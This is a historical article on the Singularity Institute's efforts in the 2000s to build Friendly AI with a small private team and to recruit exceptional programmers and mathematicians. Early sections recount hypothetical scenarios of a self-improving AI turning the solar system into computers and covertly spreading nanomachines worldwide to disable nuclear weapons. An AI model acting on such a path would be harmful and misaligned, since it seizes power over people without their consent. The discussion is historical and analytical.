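# The Singularity Institute's Search for Friendly AI Programmers in the 2000s

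## The plan to build Friendly AI with a small private team

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out to build a machine that would be more intelligent than any human and reliably do people good. From about 2003 it publicly sought a handful of exceptionally gifted programmers and mathematicians to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice on the Timelines wiki. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on a futurist mailing list, and the institute's early donors came from the same circles. Until 2006 the institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It took its present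 name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and possibly something more capable. Yudkowsky proposed that they write only a seed AI, a program less able than a human that could redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it surpassed human ability. He used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of this greater-than-human intelligence.

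Yudkowsky called the safety half of the problem Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term to AI systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however far the systems later advance. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed, because such a safeguard would fail once the AI improved. One of his examples was an AI that is given a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to solve it, killing everyone in the process. Nobody told it to do harm, but it lacks the background judgement that makes this outcome obviously unacceptable to a person.

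Self-improvement makes this harder. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) pointed out that an AI rewriting itself might make a million code changes in a row, none of which could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong. They hoped for strong guarantees about what the system is trying to do, not about whether it succeeds. They gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI that had the right goals and could accurately predict the effects of each rewrite should likewise refuse to change those goals. Making that idea precise is closer to mathematics than to ordinary software work.

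### From an AI industry to a private team

Yudkowsky's first plan called for much more than a small private team. He published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, before the institute existed. It argued that a seed AI had to come before nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules, which might soon make it possible for a war to destroy humanity. He set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005. He argued that no single project with a realistic budget could build a mind that quickly, because a mind would need an enormous amount of original design and code.

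He proposed that volunteers write the core architecture as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and alter, on the model of the Linux operating system. Companies would then adopt it because an AI that understands source code could make software cheaper to write and debug. By his figure, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States. Profit would attract more developers, whose improvements would go back into the shared code. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff once it found a major sponsor. It would pay for the prototype, run the legal and web infrastructure, and fund the final project.

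The open-source plan also depended on a few unusual people. Yudkowsky thought its final project, the seed AI itself, might need a centralised effort and would certainly need "ultra-top-flight brainpower". Among the earlier tasks, he considered a new programming language called Flare conventional enough for any competent and creative programmer. But he doubted that a team could turn the concept for the AI architecture into a design without help from very able specialists, and he planned to work out the basic design himself.

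By 1 September 2000, five weeks after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, according to the Timelines chronology. In a note at the head of the document, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not currently intend to use open-source methods. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change mainly to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a technical document that May. This understanding might allow a team to build one with fewer resources than he had supposed. If the problem proved harder than expected, the industry plan would still serve as a fallback.

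This estimate of the job's size was far smaller than the earlier one. Yudkowsky based it on his own theoretical writing and cited no working program in the note to support it.

### Why a few people might be enough

The argument for a small team begins with how quickly an AI might improve itself. A program that gets better at improving itself can use each gain to find the next, and Yudkowsky saw no particular reason for that process to level off at human intelligence. He expected AI to move quickly from well below the human level to well above it. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues added that if software is what holds AI back, then by the time somebody writes the software there may be a glut of computers on which to run many fast copies. They acknowledged that progress could also slow, since the easiest improvements come first and later ones may yield less, and that the rate was hard to estimate.

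If AI moves quickly past human ability, whoever builds it first may decide the future for everyone. In Yudkowsky's scenario of 2000, an AI somewhat beyond human ability, with a microscope and some protein-making equipment in the institute's basement, would develop full molecular nanotechnology in perhaps a couple of days. Its machines would then multiply quietly across the world until they could disable nuclear weapons. A rival project a few months behind would have no chance to do the same. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues compared humans to the first self-copying molecule, which was crude but mattered because it came first. They suggested that the first self-improving AIs might shape the future as strongly for similar reasons.

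The founders' case that a small charity could build Friendly AI relied on a further judgement, that the scarce ingredient was insight rather than hardware or labour. Yudkowsky supposed that the finished program might run on machines the institute already had, or on a supercomputer rented for a few days for a couple of million dollars. He had also given up the idea that building a mind required an industry. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". If so, a few people with that insight might succeed where a thousand competent programmers without it would fail. The later essay *Foom & Doom 1* sums up the scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team using very little computing power builds an AI that jumps to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months.

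Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 paper, gave a separate argument based on safety, quoted in the forum post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. He wrote that a main purpose of keeping the team small was to have a group that could stop and abandon a design it could not show to be safe. It is hard to imagine the AI industry of the original plan doing that, with thousands of contributors and profits at stake. Shulman's argument assumes that a small group would judge its own work severely, and he made this assumption openly by describing a team with everything else about it going well.

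People at the institute disagreed about whether it should build Friendly AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually spoke of the institute, or "a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI, but that he himself was less confident that it should try. The two had just agreed on a compromise in the bylaws that the institute would implement such an AI only "as necessary". The 2010 paper was also modest, saying that the institute was too small to do all the needed research and that the aim was to seed research programs that others could join.

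Yudkowsky was blunter in a video posted in 2011, where he described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He explained the institute's founding with the words "'Someone' is us." The quotation is second-hand, from an AI-generated report that a commenter pasted under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), but it fits Muehlhauser's account of him. Wei Dai, who wrote the post, had opposed the plan since 2004 and still thinks it was a bad one, even given what people knew at the time.

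### Flare

The institute's first software project was Flare, the programming language that Yudkowsky had thought suitable to hand over. The institute launched it as an open-source project in July 2001. In the launch message, *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001), Yudkowsky introduced Dmitriy Myshkin as the leader the board had chosen. Flare could be open source while the seed AI team remained private because it was a tool that was also useful to other programmers.

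Flare would store a program, its data and ideally its running state in XML instead of the plain text most programming languages use for programs. XML labels each piece of information and nests the pieces in a tree, so a program could attach notes to any part of its own code without disturbing the rest. Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI, in *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), that existing tools were inadequate for AI and that Flare would let an AI examine and tinker with its own source code.

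*Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute's page on the project, describes how an AI might improve code. The AI researchers declare that a function must have no side effects. The AI reads the notes attached to the function to learn what it does, changes the code, catches any violation of the declared condition, and measures the new version against stored tests. A fairly stupid program could therefore start improving code long before it could decipher the low-level instructions a processor runs.

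Some programmers disliked the idea from the start. Samantha Atkins, replying to Yudkowsky on a mailing list in *Re: PROJ: Flare* (2001), objected that XML was a format for moving data between systems and that she could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to write something so sophisticated. A larger difficulty was that the programming language was only a small part of the problem. The institute's own page described self-improving AI as at least nine-tenths cognitive science, with very little to do with language. Yudkowsky made much the same point that August in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), a message to SL4, the mailing list where the institute's early supporters met, writing that Flare was necessary but would not shape the AI. The first milestones for the AI were to get its parts working separately and then to have them produce a single thought together, with the designers arranging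 every step in advance.

According to Wikipedia's 2005 article on the institute, the institute quietly shelved Flare within a year, after its analysts decided that inventing a language to tackle AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". They now thought of using C++ or Java, two standard languages, when the time came. By April 2011, Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* gave a different reason, that the institute had turned more of its attention to Friendly AI. The Timelines chronology puts the official cancellation in 2003. Anonymous Wikipedia editors are weak sources for a decision made inside a small organisation, but their two explanations are easy to reconcile, because in both the institute had concluded that it lacked theory.

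### Theory before building

Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about the AI itself, but drew a much stricter rule from it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he had recognised the problem of Friendly AI but still wanted to press ahead. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He decided that the only safe policy was to refuse to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He wrote this account about six years later and tells it as a conversion story.

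The rule follows from the earlier claims about speed. Programmers ordinarily learn by writing something, watching it fail and repairing it. If a seed AI quickly surpasses human ability, nobody may be able to repair its first serious failure, so the programmers have to understand what they are building before they write it. Yudkowsky added that even the most careful project in the field might not be careful enough. He also acknowledged that, among AGI researchers, anyone who admitted to not being ready to write code lost standing at once.

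Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, disputed the rule in the comments on the essay. He restated the plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then building a powerful AGI. He argued that researchers without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that followed the rule was unlikely to be first. Legg assumed that somebody would build the machine regardless, and that a hurried builder who had thought about safety was better than one who had not. Another commenter replied that nobody gains by reaching a bad outcome sooner, and did not count an AI with unknown goals as a win for anybody.

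Another comment in the same thread expressed doubt that finishing the theory and writing the program could be separated. It argued that a proof of an AI's safety has to cover the actual code, since one arithmetic overflow could turn a trivial preference into an overwhelming one, and that such a complete solution would already be a working AGI. On this view, anyone working on either step would have to understand the theory and be able to program.

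The rule left a newly hired programmer with a peculiar job. The language project had ended, and work on the AI could not start until someone solved a problem that was still beyond everyone. According to Wikipedia in 2005, the choice between C++ and Java was still to come, at the launch of "a full-scale implementation effort". In the meantime the institute needed people who could help complete the theory, although the job description it released in June 2004 was titled "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer".

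## What the institute required of a Friendly AI programmer

Before the institute released its job description, Yudkowsky had written a longer and blunter account of the people he wanted, titled "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". He posted this essay on the SL4 wiki, which members of the mailing list could edit. Tyler Emerson, who became the institute's executive director in March 2004, linked to it in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, under the words "Team member requirements", and asked anyone who might be suitable to read it before getting in touch (Emerson, 2004).

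The bulletin went out on 18 May 2004, so Yudkowsky wrote this requirements page before then. Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, dates it to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24. A user of Less Wrong, the rationality forum that opened in 2009, dated it to about 2002, and Yudkowsky did not correct that date when he replied. He expected the team to work in Java, which makes sense only if the institute had already given up on Flare, as it did in 2002 or 2003. The most likely year is 2003, though the page was on a wiki and Yudkowsky may have written it over several months.

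The passages discussed here are those quoted by Kaufman, a programmer and blogger. One of the machine learning researchers he had been talking to held the page against Yudkowsky, and Kaufman wanted to know whether it should count in judging MIRI as it was in 2017. He chose extracts that conveyed the page's flavour, so they may make it look odder than the full text would.

### Core work and places for "nongeniuses"

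Yudkowsky divided the programming by how much of the AI a person would have to understand. Some tasks would be easy to separate from the deep problems of AI, and any decent "True Hacker", in the older sense of a highly skilled programmer who loves the craft, could see what was needed and do it. He called these positions "slots for nongeniuses", which implies that everyone else on the team would be a genius. He did not know how many such tasks there would be, so he warned that the slots might be limited and that competition for them would be very tight. To fill them, he wanted people with programming ability, experience and a record of steady, reliable output.

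Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in July 2001, in a mailing-list message about whether the AI could be open source. He wrote that the team could give a loosely associated programmer, perhaps a part-time volunteer, any part of the work that it could isolate and define clearly. An API would separate that part from the rest. An API is a fixed set of rules that lets programmers use software without knowing how it works inside. The remaining work would require continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team, and he expected the problem to grow as they tried to solve it.

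The outer jobs depended on the inner ones under this arrangement, because a lesser programmer could take on a task only after somebody who understood the whole design had decided how to separate it from the rest. In May 2004 nobody was ready to do that. Emerson reported that the framework for the AI's architecture was nearly complete, but that much of the Friendliness theory, which had to come first, remained unfinished. He said the search was for the core team and asked for "the very best we can find".

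### Knowledge, doctorates and Java

Even for the separable tasks, Yudkowsky suggested that candidates learn some basic cognitive science, the study of the mind through fields such as psychology, neuroscience and computing. Emerson asked for more from the development team in the bulletin, which listed expertise in both software engineering and cognitive science. Both subjects suited the institute's design at the time. Its architecture came from Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a theory of how the parts of a mind fit together, which the programmers would have to turn into working software.

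The page gave no credit for academic training in AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in the subject "negatively useful", but that he would not hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them or disqualify them permanently. He was joking, at least in part, but he did distrust the field's habits. In 2008 he complained that nearly everyone working on AGI was rushing to write code without first looking for an adequate theory. If he was right, people who had spent years building AI programs might have learned the wrong approach. Yudkowsky also had a stake in the question, since he had no degree and led a project that most academics would not have funded.

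He told candidates that they would probably, but not definitely, work in Java. He later explained on Less Wrong that he had wanted a language that was reasonably fast, ran well on many processors, kept programs from interfering with the rest of the machine, and had large companies behind it to find its faults. Above all, he had wanted to avoid C++. That does not fit well with Wikipedia's 2005 report that the institute was still considering both languages. He had expected to start coding "in a few years", a forecast he later laughed at, and had imagined a much larger program than he did when he wrote the explanation.

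### Motives, and scaring people away

Yudkowsky expected candidates to have what he called a sharp sense of Singularity ethics. Emerson's bulletin also asked for "Singularitarians" with technical expertise, meaning people already committed to bringing about the Singularity and making it go well. Unlike an ordinary software company, the institute could not hire people who cared mainly about the salary, because the Friendly AI team would be choosing the goals of a superhuman machine. Its members had to be willing to abandon an unsafe design, and a brilliant programmer who wanted to be first or famous could do more harm than good.

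Near the end of the quoted material, Yudkowsky said that much of the page was there for "the express purpose of scaring people away". He added that it was true to the best of his knowledge, but much of it was obvious to anyone with the right moral sense. He said the people he would eventually hire did not need to read it all, because they could work out the rest from a hint.

The job requirements were unusual in that, by Yudkowsky's account, a candidate who learned something about the project's ethics from the page was probably not the person he was looking for. This method would be defensible if most applicants were hopeless and a few were obviously right, because it would save a lot of time. But discouragement affects people according to their confidence, not their ability, and the institute later found that it had put off some people it wanted.

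When Kaufman asked about the page in 2017, Yudkowsky skimmed it and declined to retract it. He chose Kaufman's comparison to a scientist who rereads an old paper and would no longer put things that way because the science has moved on.

### Grades of ability

Yudkowsky explained more fully what he meant by exceptional ability in three consecutive blog posts in September 2008. He opened with E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a celebrated book on probability theory. A friend who had borrowed the book compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, because vampires in fantasy stories grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and the friend awkwardly said no. He also asked Marcello Herreshoff, who had worked with him, whether he knew anyone with substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway, whom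 he had met at a summer mathematics camp.

Yudkowsky considered some comforting explanations, such as that Conway's talent was specialised and would not carry over to AI. He also took seriously the possibility that Conway was simply more intelligent than he was in every respect. In that case, a young person of Conway's ability, once told the basics, might solve the problems that had held him up for years and then go further than he could. He said that a major reason for writing his posts was the hope that such a person would read them.

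In the next post, *Competent Elites*, Yudkowsky described his surprise at how able successful people were. He had thought venture capitalists were fools in suits until he heard one, Steve Jurvetson, criticize an analogy between the immune system and a proposed defence against hostile nanotechnology. Jurvetson pointed out that natural viruses face a trade-off between how badly they harm their hosts and how easily they spread, and that closer connections between populations had led to larger pandemics. Yudkowsky had been waiting behind him to make a weaker version of the objection. At a gathering where about half the guests were chief executives, he found that they understood difficult topics faster than most people and made fewer mistakes. He also went to a mainstream AI conference, judged the ordinary researchers there far less able than the field's big names, and left early.

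The third post, *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008), concerned people who wanted to build AGI. Yudkowsky recalled a pleasant man who was eager to start on Friendly AI and who "didn't have a hope". The man replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry was not intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anyone to help him. The reply was reasonable by ordinary standards, since someone with such a degree is well above average. Yudkowsky thought it showed how hard it is for people to distinguish between levels of intelligence above their own.

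Yudkowsky reasoned that people recognise ability by following what an able person does. An observer who can follow only part of an argument knows that its author is ahead, but has little way to tell how far. He guessed that everyone more than about one standard deviation above the observer (15 points on the usual IQ scale) starts to blur together. He called this a "cool-sounding wild guess" and had no measurements to support it. He added that being the best in the world does not put a person near the limit of what is possible, since the best physicist in ancient Greece probably could not have imagined Newton.

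If Yudkowsky was right, an unsuitable applicant could not be expected to know it and would find any explanation insulting. Supporters would also overestimate the number of suitable people, because someone who finds every professor brilliant would see tens of thousands of candidates. Yudkowsky would have the same trouble judging people more able than himself, which is perhaps why he asked his friends about Jaynes and Conway.

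Yudkowsky did not think existing AGI researchers were the natural recruits. At one of the field's first conferences, he had lunch with the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation, a man with better credentials, more experience and at least three times his pay. The man turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone who rejected evolution could understand minds well enough to build one, and he concluded that people could start an AGI project without having to pass any test. He rated the typical attendee at AGI conferences a step above the ordinary mainstream researcher, but below leading figures such as John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

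He attributed this to selection. In the early days, he argued, someone like McCarthy would attempt AGI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 researchers of that calibre understood the difficulty and left to succeed at something else, so the field consisted of people who did not recognise how hard the problem was. He made exceptions for some, including the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and anyone who "spoke fluent Bayesian", meaning that they reasoned easily with probabilities and revised them in light of evidence. The one bright young man who had impressed him in this way worked at a hedge fund; they had met at his most recent AGI conference.

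### Objections to the ranking

All this rests on Yudkowsky's impressions, as he acknowledged. He called the successful people he had met an extremely biased sample, because he met them at events whose organisers had invited him and then talked to the interesting ones. He rated the roboticist Rodney Brooks very highly, though he disagreed with Brooks's theories of AI, and admitted that he could not tell what had made Brooks seem so formidable.

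One commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was relying on how quick and sparkling people seemed, when he should have been measuring whether they produced more. Another observed that chief executives win their jobs partly by seeming clever and inspiring confidence. The economist Robin Hanson added that Yudkowsky might find famous people impressive only because he was using the same cues that had led everyone else to promote them. Yudkowsky accepted the point but doubted that it explained everything, since he had talked mathematics with some of these people. He said that he was not trying to choose among twenty almost equally qualified job candidates, and claimed only to be right most of the time about large differences.

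That is a fair defence of turning away the chemist, but a weaker one of searching for the one or two best people alive, where the differences that matter are small or lie above the judge's own level. Herreshoff raised the related difficulty that, because mathematics was his own strong suit, exceptional mathematical ability was the highest kind of intelligence he could detect. He rated Yudkowsky far above Conway in philosophical intuition, but warned that if the guess about standard deviations was right, he would be unable to distinguish between levels of great philosophical ability.

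James Miller, commenting on *Above-Average AI Scientists*, disputed the need for such people. He argued that most innovations have benefited humanity by gradually improving existing products, and that for this purpose fifty people who could just manage a chemistry master's are worth far more than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. Carl Shulman replied that when the task is to develop new techniques, a fifty-fold difference in productivity between the weakest and strongest mathematicians or programmers would not be surprising. He distinguished the claim that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would outdo six geniuses working alone from the very different claim that 2,000 passable programmers would outdo them all. Miller answered that the chemist could contribute in both cases if he learned to program.

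The requirements page had left some room for Miller's chemist, in the few places for nongeniuses. Miller and Shulman disagreed about how AI would arrive. If it comes from thousands of small improvements, Miller is right and the institute was recruiting for the wrong project. Shulman's position depends on the institute's assumption that insight was the scarce ingredient.

A commenter named Phil thought that intelligence was the wrong quantity to maximise in someone who proposed to build a dangerous machine. He suggested multiplying a person's intelligence by their precision and dividing by their own estimate of their precision, so that overconfidence would lower the score. A reply proposed dividing intelligence by one plus the gap between actual and estimated precision, which would penalise both overconfidence and underconfidence. Neither score could have been calculated, but the worry behind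 them was serious for a team that meant to build only once it was satisfied that its theory was sound, because a very intelligent person who was too easily satisfied would defeat the purpose of waiting.

### The bar in December 2009

Yudkowsky restated the standard on Less Wrong in December 2009, replying to a suggestion to recruit from the staff of Google, Intel and IBM that this was "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted people from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the programming olympiads, young superstars of other kinds, older superstars with experience, and as much "diversity of genius" as he could fit into a very small group.

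He explained that the professional skills he needed did not exist, so he looked for proof of relevant talent and of how fast a person learned. A firm that needs a database engineer can hire somebody who has already built databases. But nobody had built a Friendly AI or worked out its theory, so no employment history, not even ten years at Google, could show that a candidate was able to do it.

Olympiad results offered a different sort of evidence. In the IMO, school pupils from many countries write proofs for six unfamiliar problems over two days, and in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) they write programs to solve hard puzzles. The rankings do not depend on an interviewer's impression, which is useful if people are bad at judging levels above their own, although Yudkowsky did not make this argument himself. Readers disagreed about whether olympiads measure the right thing.

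The standard had changed since the requirements page. Yudkowsky had once asked the lesser programmers for experience and reliable output, but these now appeared only in the phrase about older superstars. He said in the same discussion that the page needed updating and he had not looked at it in a long while, but it was still online and readers still took it as his current view.

### From programmers to mathematicians

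By this time Yudkowsky no longer thought of the work chiefly as programming. In the exchange about Java he wrote that anyone able to write an AI at all could write the code parts in C, because "AI is not a coding problem". C is an old, minimal language that does little to protect programmers from their own mistakes. He now treated the choice of language as a detail, though a few years earlier the institute had tried to invent its own.

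One participant objected that C would allow buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and that one might overwrite the AI's main goal. The reply was that proving the absence of buffer overflows would be trivial compared with the team's other formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its designers specified. According to another comment, the AI would contain some complicated algorithms that had to run fast and give reproducible results, and it would have to prove things about its own code, but most of people's contributions would not be low-level code.

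The change followed from the decision to finish the theory first. Somebody had to define what it means for a program to have a goal, and then prove that the program keeps that goal each time it rewrites itself. Good programmers can implement such a result but are not especially likely to find it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected the core team to be creative while coding. If most of the creative work now came before the code, programming skill was no longer the first thing to look for.

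He applied the new standard to himself. In the 2008 posts he regretted not having studied mathematics full-time throughout his youth. In a 2011 interview he said he planned to study it for at least a year before working on the decision theory of self-modifying systems, the mathematics of how an agent should choose when one of its options is to change itself. Asked why he wanted to study mathematics, he answered, "A sense of inadequacy." He did not expect the theory to require the deepest mathematics, and his plan still ended with implementing the AI and running it.

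The institute stated the preference openly in a June 2012 post on Less Wrong, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*. The post explained that the institute had aimed its recruiting at mathematics and computer science because much of the work on Friendly AI required researchers to invent new mathematics. It gave three reasons for wanting young people: they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, they had not yet settled into careers and competition for status, and they were better at inventing new mathematics before their abilities declined with age. Only the last reason concerns talent, since the first two are about whether a person could be persuaded to join, and a gifted mathematician of fifty might fail on both while being able to do the work. Yudkowsky's 2009 list had included older superstars. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, another 2012 post, called for "superhero mathematicians".

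### Working for the institute without joining the team

These standards did not apply to everyone who worked for the institute. When readers told Yudkowsky that the requirements page had made them doubt they could be of any use, he replied in December 2009 that it was for people who wanted to join "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not for those who wanted to work for the institute in another capacity. He added that Olympiad results would help to get his attention if a candidate was writing to him rather than to Anna Salamon, who handled applications for the institute's visiting programme.

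Yudkowsky explained the difference by saying that Salamon and the colleagues around Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, were better at cooperating than he was and could work with a much larger group of people. So a candidate for the Friendly AI team had to be suited to the problem and able to work with Yudkowsky, and a very able mathematician who couldn't work with him might still have done well at the institute under somebody else.

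Other work had been open to less exceptional people from early on. Besides its call for the core team, Emerson's bulletin asked for graphic designers, writers and people who could get a website high in search rankings. They would run a campaign timed to the film *I, Robot* that questioned whether Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics could make an AI moral. Volunteers could also join an online planning meeting every Sunday. The requirements page suggested that readers who were not geniuses donate, as one such reader recalled in 2009, but it mentioned no role besides donor and programmer.

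By the end of 2009, the institute was offering a wider range of work. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) invited people to help improve the Less Wrong wiki, make popular videos about AI risk, publicise the forecasting website The Uncertain Future, and write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might take off. It also offered research on decision theory and on "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Yudkowsky considered decision theory central to Friendly AI, so a visitor could work on part of the team's problem without meeting the team's requirements. The word "non-dangerous" suggests that the institute did not intend to share all of its research on those foundations.

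## The public calls for team members and who answered them

The institute first looked for programmers among its followers on SL4, who had been discussing superintelligent AI, transhumanism (the use of technology to go beyond ordinary human abilities) and threats to human survival since February 2000. In an update posted there on 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", according to the Timelines chronology. He also hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality that would attract such programmers.

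The institute had little to offer a recruit at that point. Brian and Sabine Atkins had stopped paying for Yudkowsky's research fellowship the previous November because of financial troubles. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that another donor had covered only the next four months. If no more money came, he would live on his savings and then look for a job that left him some energy for the project. He said he would count that as a failure, because the work "cannot realistically be done on a part-time basis".

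The institute filled the director's post first. Emerson took it in March 2004 and sent out a detailed call for programmers within three months.

### The bulletin of May 2004

Emerson put the call in the institute's first bulletin, under the heading "AI Project Update". He described a coming software project that would produce the world's first AGI, a Friendly seed AI. The design would follow a theoretical framework that he reported was close to completion. The framework was derived from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, but he described it as "much more comprehensive and sophisticated" than the published paper.

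The institute could not start building yet because, Emerson wrote, its policy was to hold back any project that might threaten humanity's existence until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. He reported strong progress on a formal theory of Friendliness, to which *Creating Friendly AI* had been an informal precursor, and said that work would continue until the theory was "complete enough" for the project to begin. Such a proof is a much higher standard than a "complete enough" theory, and Emerson did not explain how the institute would know when it had met either.

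He nevertheless thought the institute was close enough to begin forming the team. He called the search for developers a "top priority", though he placed it eighth among the bulletin's sixteen items, after the film campaign, the appeal for funds and the list of recent donors. The team had two confirmed members, Yudkowsky and one unnamed person. Volunteers who "make the grade" might be able to start at once, part-time or full-time.

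Emerson did not say what a new member would do in the meantime. The formal theory was holding up the project, but he asked for expertise in cognitive science and software engineering, which was less obviously suited to that theory than to the architecture.

The call was for "volunteers," and Emerson mentioned no pay for anyone who joined Yudkowsky, although elsewhere in the same bulletin he was trying to raise a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky himself. A programmer who wanted to work full-time would have needed savings or a patron. Part-time work was easier to arrange, but Yudkowsky had said eighteen months earlier that his own share of the work could not be done part-time.

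The call went to a small circle. Emerson listed nine donors for March and April and thanked nine volunteers by name. More people than that read SL4 and the institute's website, so the lists understate how many saw the call, but they give some idea of how few were committed enough to give money or time. Emerson wrote that the movement "advances by word of mouth" and asked readers to tell others about the institute.

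The film campaign reached a wider audience. According to Wikipedia's 2005 article on the institute, the institute's website about Asimov's Three Laws opened in July 2004, two days before *I, Robot*, and was widely discussed. Slashdot, a technology news site popular with programmers, linked to it. This was probably the institute's best chance that year to reach good programmers who had never heard of it, but the campaign as Emerson had described it did not include recruiting them.

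### Michael Wilson and the other early supporters

On 1 June 2004, two weeks after the bulletin, the institute released its job description and announced that Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, had become an Associate Researcher. According to Wikipedia, he was the institute's second official researcher, after Yudkowsky.

Wilson may have been the unnamed second team member in Emerson's count. The dates fit, but an associate researcher was not necessarily on the Friendly AI team. It is also unclear whether he came to the institute through its public calls. A Michael Wilson gave the institute $200 in March or April 2004. If this was the same man, the bulletin cannot have first drawn him to the institute, because he donated before it went out.

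The bulletin also named people who helped in other ways. Emerson thanked Nick Hay as one of the nine volunteers but gave him no research title. Michael Anissimov had volunteered for two years before becoming advocacy director in April 2004. Michael Roy Ames, another of the nine, set up a Canadian branch that year so that Canadian donors could claim tax relief. Christian Rovner, whom Emerson thanked for eight straight weeks of progress, had coordinated the volunteers since 2002. The institute's supporters were evidently willing to work hard, but it found organisers and publicists among them more easily than researchers.

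In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley. The advantage of the move, according to Wikipedia, was that dozens of donors and supporters lived there. That November, Wikipedia's article on the institute still listed only Yudkowsky and Wilson as researchers.

### The argument over "one mad genius"

Wilson himself doubted that a larger team would help much. He explained why in 2005 in a discussion Chris Paget started on seedaiwannabees, a mailing list evidently meant for people who hoped to do this kind of work. That September, Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, copied Wilson's message to SL4 so that more people could take part, and argued against his view.

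Wilson based his case on the difficulty of dividing the work. He thought AGI was very hard to understand, even harder to explain, and could not be split into components that a programmer could use without knowing their internals. He had tried to design an AGI with other people and found that collaboration failed for any substantial design, at least while the field was so young. He had also worked on commercial software projects, both as a leader and under others. A software engineer he respected had once told him that really innovative software almost always came from a "single mad genius", and Wilson would not be surprised if the first AGI did too.

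Wilson thought the architect would have to build on earlier thinkers and study how both geniuses and fools had failed, and might have a team to carry out instructions and design the less central systems. The requirements page had offered lesser programmers similar work. But Wilson's scheme left little room for the group of exceptional colleagues the institute had been seeking for more than two years. If the first AGI needed a single architect, the institute either already had that person in Yudkowsky or needed to find someone to replace him.

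Justin Corwin thought the idea of the lone inventor was popular, particularly in America, but had no evidence behind it. He could not think of anyone who deserved credit for both the innovative theory and the complete final design of a complicated part of the modern world. His main example was Google, which looked like one simple idea from two graduate students, but other people designed the clusters of computers it ran on, the file system that held its data, and MapReduce, the software that split large computations among many machines. The founders may have seen the need for these systems and helped specify them, but the systems then shaped what Google could do in ways the founders had not planned.

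Wilson could have answered that he had already allowed for this, since a file system is the sort of supporting work he would have given to the implementers. Corwin's example is still a problem for him, because it suggests that nobody can tell in advance which parts will be central. Corwin accepted that AI was more tightly connected than most software and needed more central planning. He wanted only to have more than one person doing significant work on the core, not a research centre or a Microsoft business unit.

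Corwin's better argument was that a single person is "too prone to conceptual mistakes and self induced theory blocks". People get stuck, run out of new ideas or drift towards the problems they find more interesting, so nobody solves every problem within their ability. Mistakes were a greater danger for the institute than for most software projects because it could not rely on a failed program to expose them. Somebody else had to understand the theory well enough to find them on paper.

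Both men had a stake in the matter. Wilson held a research post at the institute, and Corwin's signature linked to the website of Adaptive AI, another AGI project. Neither could cite a finished AGI as evidence. Wilson was generalising from his own collaboration, which may have failed because of the people or the design. Corwin was generalising from systems that are much easier to divide than a mind.

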